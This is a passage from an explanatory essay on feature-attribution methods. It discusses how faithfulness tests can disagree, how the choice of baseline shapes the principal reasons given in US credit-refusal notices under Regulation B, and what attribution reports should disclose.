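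Lee and colleagues acknowledge that success on hand-built models may not carry over to real ones. Failure seems more informative than success. If a method gives the wrong answer to the question it is meant to answer on a model that researchers understand, they have little reason to trust it on a complex one. A method that passes may still fail on behaviour that the tests don't include.

### What a faithfulness test leaves open

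Tests of faithfulness also need justification, because different tests can rank different explanations highest. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, divide each test into three parts. The comparisons are the altered inputs on which the test runs the model. The assessment determines which response counts in the explanation's favour, and the aggregation combines the assessments into one score. They call a choice of all three a faithfulness specification, and rewrite eight published criteria in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations.

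| Criterion | Comparisons | Favourable response | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes to the input | Attributions predict the change in output | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features replaced | Summed attributions track the drop in output | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Selected features deleted | Output falls | One comparison |
| Area over the perturbation curve | Top-ranked features perturbed in order | Output falls early | Mean |
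| Prediction gap, important features | Top-ranked features perturbed | Output changes | Mean |
| Sufficiency | Only selected features kept | Output stays high | One comparison |
| Insertion | Top-ranked features restored in order | Output rises early | Mean |
| Prediction gap, unimportant features | Other features perturbed | Output stays the same | Mean |

Agreeing on the replacement value isn't enough to make these criteria agree. Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four on/off features that outputs 20 when all are on. Turning off one feature lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. They score three attributions, always replacing features with zero, and use the top two features for sufficiency and comprehensiveness:

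| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(12, 3, 2, 1)$ | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| $(2, 4, 3, 1)$ | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| $(2, 1, 4, 3)$ | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different attribution scores best on each criterion. The first attribution exactly predicts the effect of removing each feature on its own. Keeping only the second attribution's top two features preserves the most output, and removing the third attribution's top two features reduces it the most.

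Shanklin and colleagues argue that every explanation must be faithful, but that faithfulness alone is not enough. An explanation has to be accurate about the model, but a list of numbers doesn't specify what is being claimed. A set of selected features could mean that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to support it. How people use the explanation determines which claim it should make, and therefore which test is appropriate.

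This is persuasive for the eight criteria, but they agree partly because of how they were selected. The framework admits only tests that compare the outputs of a fixed model, not tests that retrain it. Researchers who think a faithful explanation must describe a network's internal computation may also disagree about what faithfulness means.

### Reasons for refusing credit

In US credit law, the purpose of an explanation is unusually well documented. A creditor that refuses an application must usually send a notice stating the "principal reasons". Regulation B implements this requirement, which dates from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under the official interpretation, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". The creditor may not leave out a principal reason, but it doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against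 the applicant.

The requirement still applies when the creditor uses a complex model. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its guidance on such models in 2025, and a 2026 rule changed other parts of Regulation B. Shanklin and colleagues say that neither step affected the duty to give reasons or the official interpretation they rely on.

They examine a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed and that the bank later tried to patent. It works as follows:

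1. Group related features into factors that make sense to an applicant, such as credit history.
2. Choose an approved reference applicant, who serves as the baseline.
3. Use the Shapley value to divide the difference between the two applicants' scores among the factors. The score is the log-odds of default, so a higher score is worse.
4. List the factors with the largest contributions as the principal reasons.

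Shanklin and colleagues show that this procedure is equivalent to choosing the notice that does best on a faithfulness test. The test replaces random groups of factors with the reference applicant's values, using the Shapley kernel, and correlates the improvement in the score with the share of the notice's factors that are in the group. This correlation ranks notices of the same length in the same order as the average Shapley contribution of their factors.

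The setting gives good reasons to use an approved reference. The notice explains why the creditor refused an applicant instead of approving her, and Congress also intended it to show applicants where they fell short. For the second purpose, Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference near the approval threshold, in the direction of the refused applicant. The bank's procedure allows this, but its published illustration uses the favourable 75th percentile of every predictor, a profile that may be far above the threshold.

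The official interpretation supports a reference near the threshold but doesn't require one. It gives two examples of acceptable methods: comparing the applicant with the average among people at or slightly above the passing score, and comparing her with the average among all applicants. In the earlier lending example, comparing a refused applicant with all applicants made both her income and her debts count in her favour, so the second method would have given her no reason for the refusal.

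Even a reference exactly at the threshold can leave the principal reason undecided. That lender's score was income minus twice debts, with a pass mark of 30. The applicant had an income of 40 and debts of 10. Suppose people at the pass mark have, on average, an income of 60 and debts of 15.

| Reference | Income | Debts | Contribution of income | Contribution of debts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest point on the pass mark | 42 | 6 | $-2$ | $-8$ |
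| Average person at the pass mark | 60 | 15 | $-20$ | $+10$ |

With the first reference, her debts are the main reason for the refusal, but with the second, the main reason is her income, and her debts count in her favour. The bank's procedure allows the nearest point, and the official interpretation endorses an average like the second, so both have some support. Which point is nearest also depends on how the lender scales income relative to debts.

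Shanklin and colleagues find no clear answer on how to treat interactions. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit together raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4, but neither has an effect alone. A past late payment adds 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value gives 2 to each interacting factor, so a notice with two reasons lists the late payment and the inquiries. But correcting either interacting factor alone would lower the log-odds by 4. If the credit-use figure were a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

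Ranking factors by their individual effects fixes this case. But if either of an applicant's two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, this method gives both a score of zero, as occlusion does. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the bank would need to explain why shares of responsibility should determine which reasons an applicant sees.

They leave the assessment and aggregation for future work. They also take the grouping of features, the number of reasons and the log-odds scale as given, although each could change the notice.

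### How much a purpose can settle

Justifying a perturbation by its purpose lets people criticize the choice. For example, a bank that explains refusals by comparing applicants with an excellent one has to answer the objection that nobody needs an excellent record to get the loan. The human study by Yeh and colleagues also gives some evidence that matching the perturbation to the question helps people.

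The opposing view is that purposes are often too vague to determine a calculation, and that one explanation may serve several purposes. Credit notices, for example, are meant both to help applicants qualify and to discourage discrimination by making lenders state the real basis of their decisions. Factors an applicant can't change are as important as those she can for discouraging discrimination, but less important for helping her qualify. Since a notice has room for only a few reasons, the two purposes could require different notices.

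Each view seems right about part of the choice. In the credit case, the purpose is a strong reason to reject comparison with all applicants, but it doesn't settle which of two references on the pass mark to use. The lender could calculate the reasons with every reference the purpose allows. If all the references give the same principal reason, the choice between them doesn't matter for the notice. If they don't, the lender has to choose on other grounds or tell the applicant about both results.

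### Disclosure

An analyst who can't fully justify a perturbation can still report it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that a result's dependence on the baseline is a failure only if the researcher doesn't state the baseline or presents the attribution as the single correct one. Its ten-item checklist covers the five choices by which it classifies methods, along with the surrounding details:

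- **The question:** the model and the output to explain, what counts as a feature, and the baseline.
- **The method:** the meaning of a missing feature or the perturbation distribution, the path or sampling scheme, the axioms the method satisfies, and the approximation error and random seeds.
- **The evidence:** a check that the attribution depends on what the model has learned, measures of faithfulness and stability, and the known failure modes that might apply.

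These details let other researchers reproduce an attribution and work out why two results differ. The survey recommends first checking that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, then comparing their baselines and treatments of missing features, and then measuring their approximation errors. Only disagreement that remains after these checks is substantive. The gap between KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling on the cancelling features, for instance, is probably due to approximation error.

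Disclosing a choice doesn't make it appropriate. The survey presents the checklist as a proposal rather than an agreed standard, and doesn't restrict which methods researchers may use. None of the ten items requires researchers to state the attribution's purpose or explain why the baseline suits it.

One of the survey's examples of a complete report has this limitation. It describes SHAP values for a credit-risk model with 14 features, gives the baseline as 1,000 rows from the training data, and includes a warning that income and debt-to-income ratio are correlated at 0.71. A reader can tell from the baseline that the attributions compare each applicant with the whole training population, which may be a poor way to explain a refusal.

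The example also reports an infidelity of 0.012 under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. This noise is a different perturbation from the one used to compute the SHAP values, and the report gives no reason to care about it. The score is hard to interpret without knowing how much the model's output varied under the noise. Shanklin and colleagues recommend publishing the justification along with the specification. Here, the researcher would have to explain why the training population is the right comparison and why small Gaussian changes are the right test.
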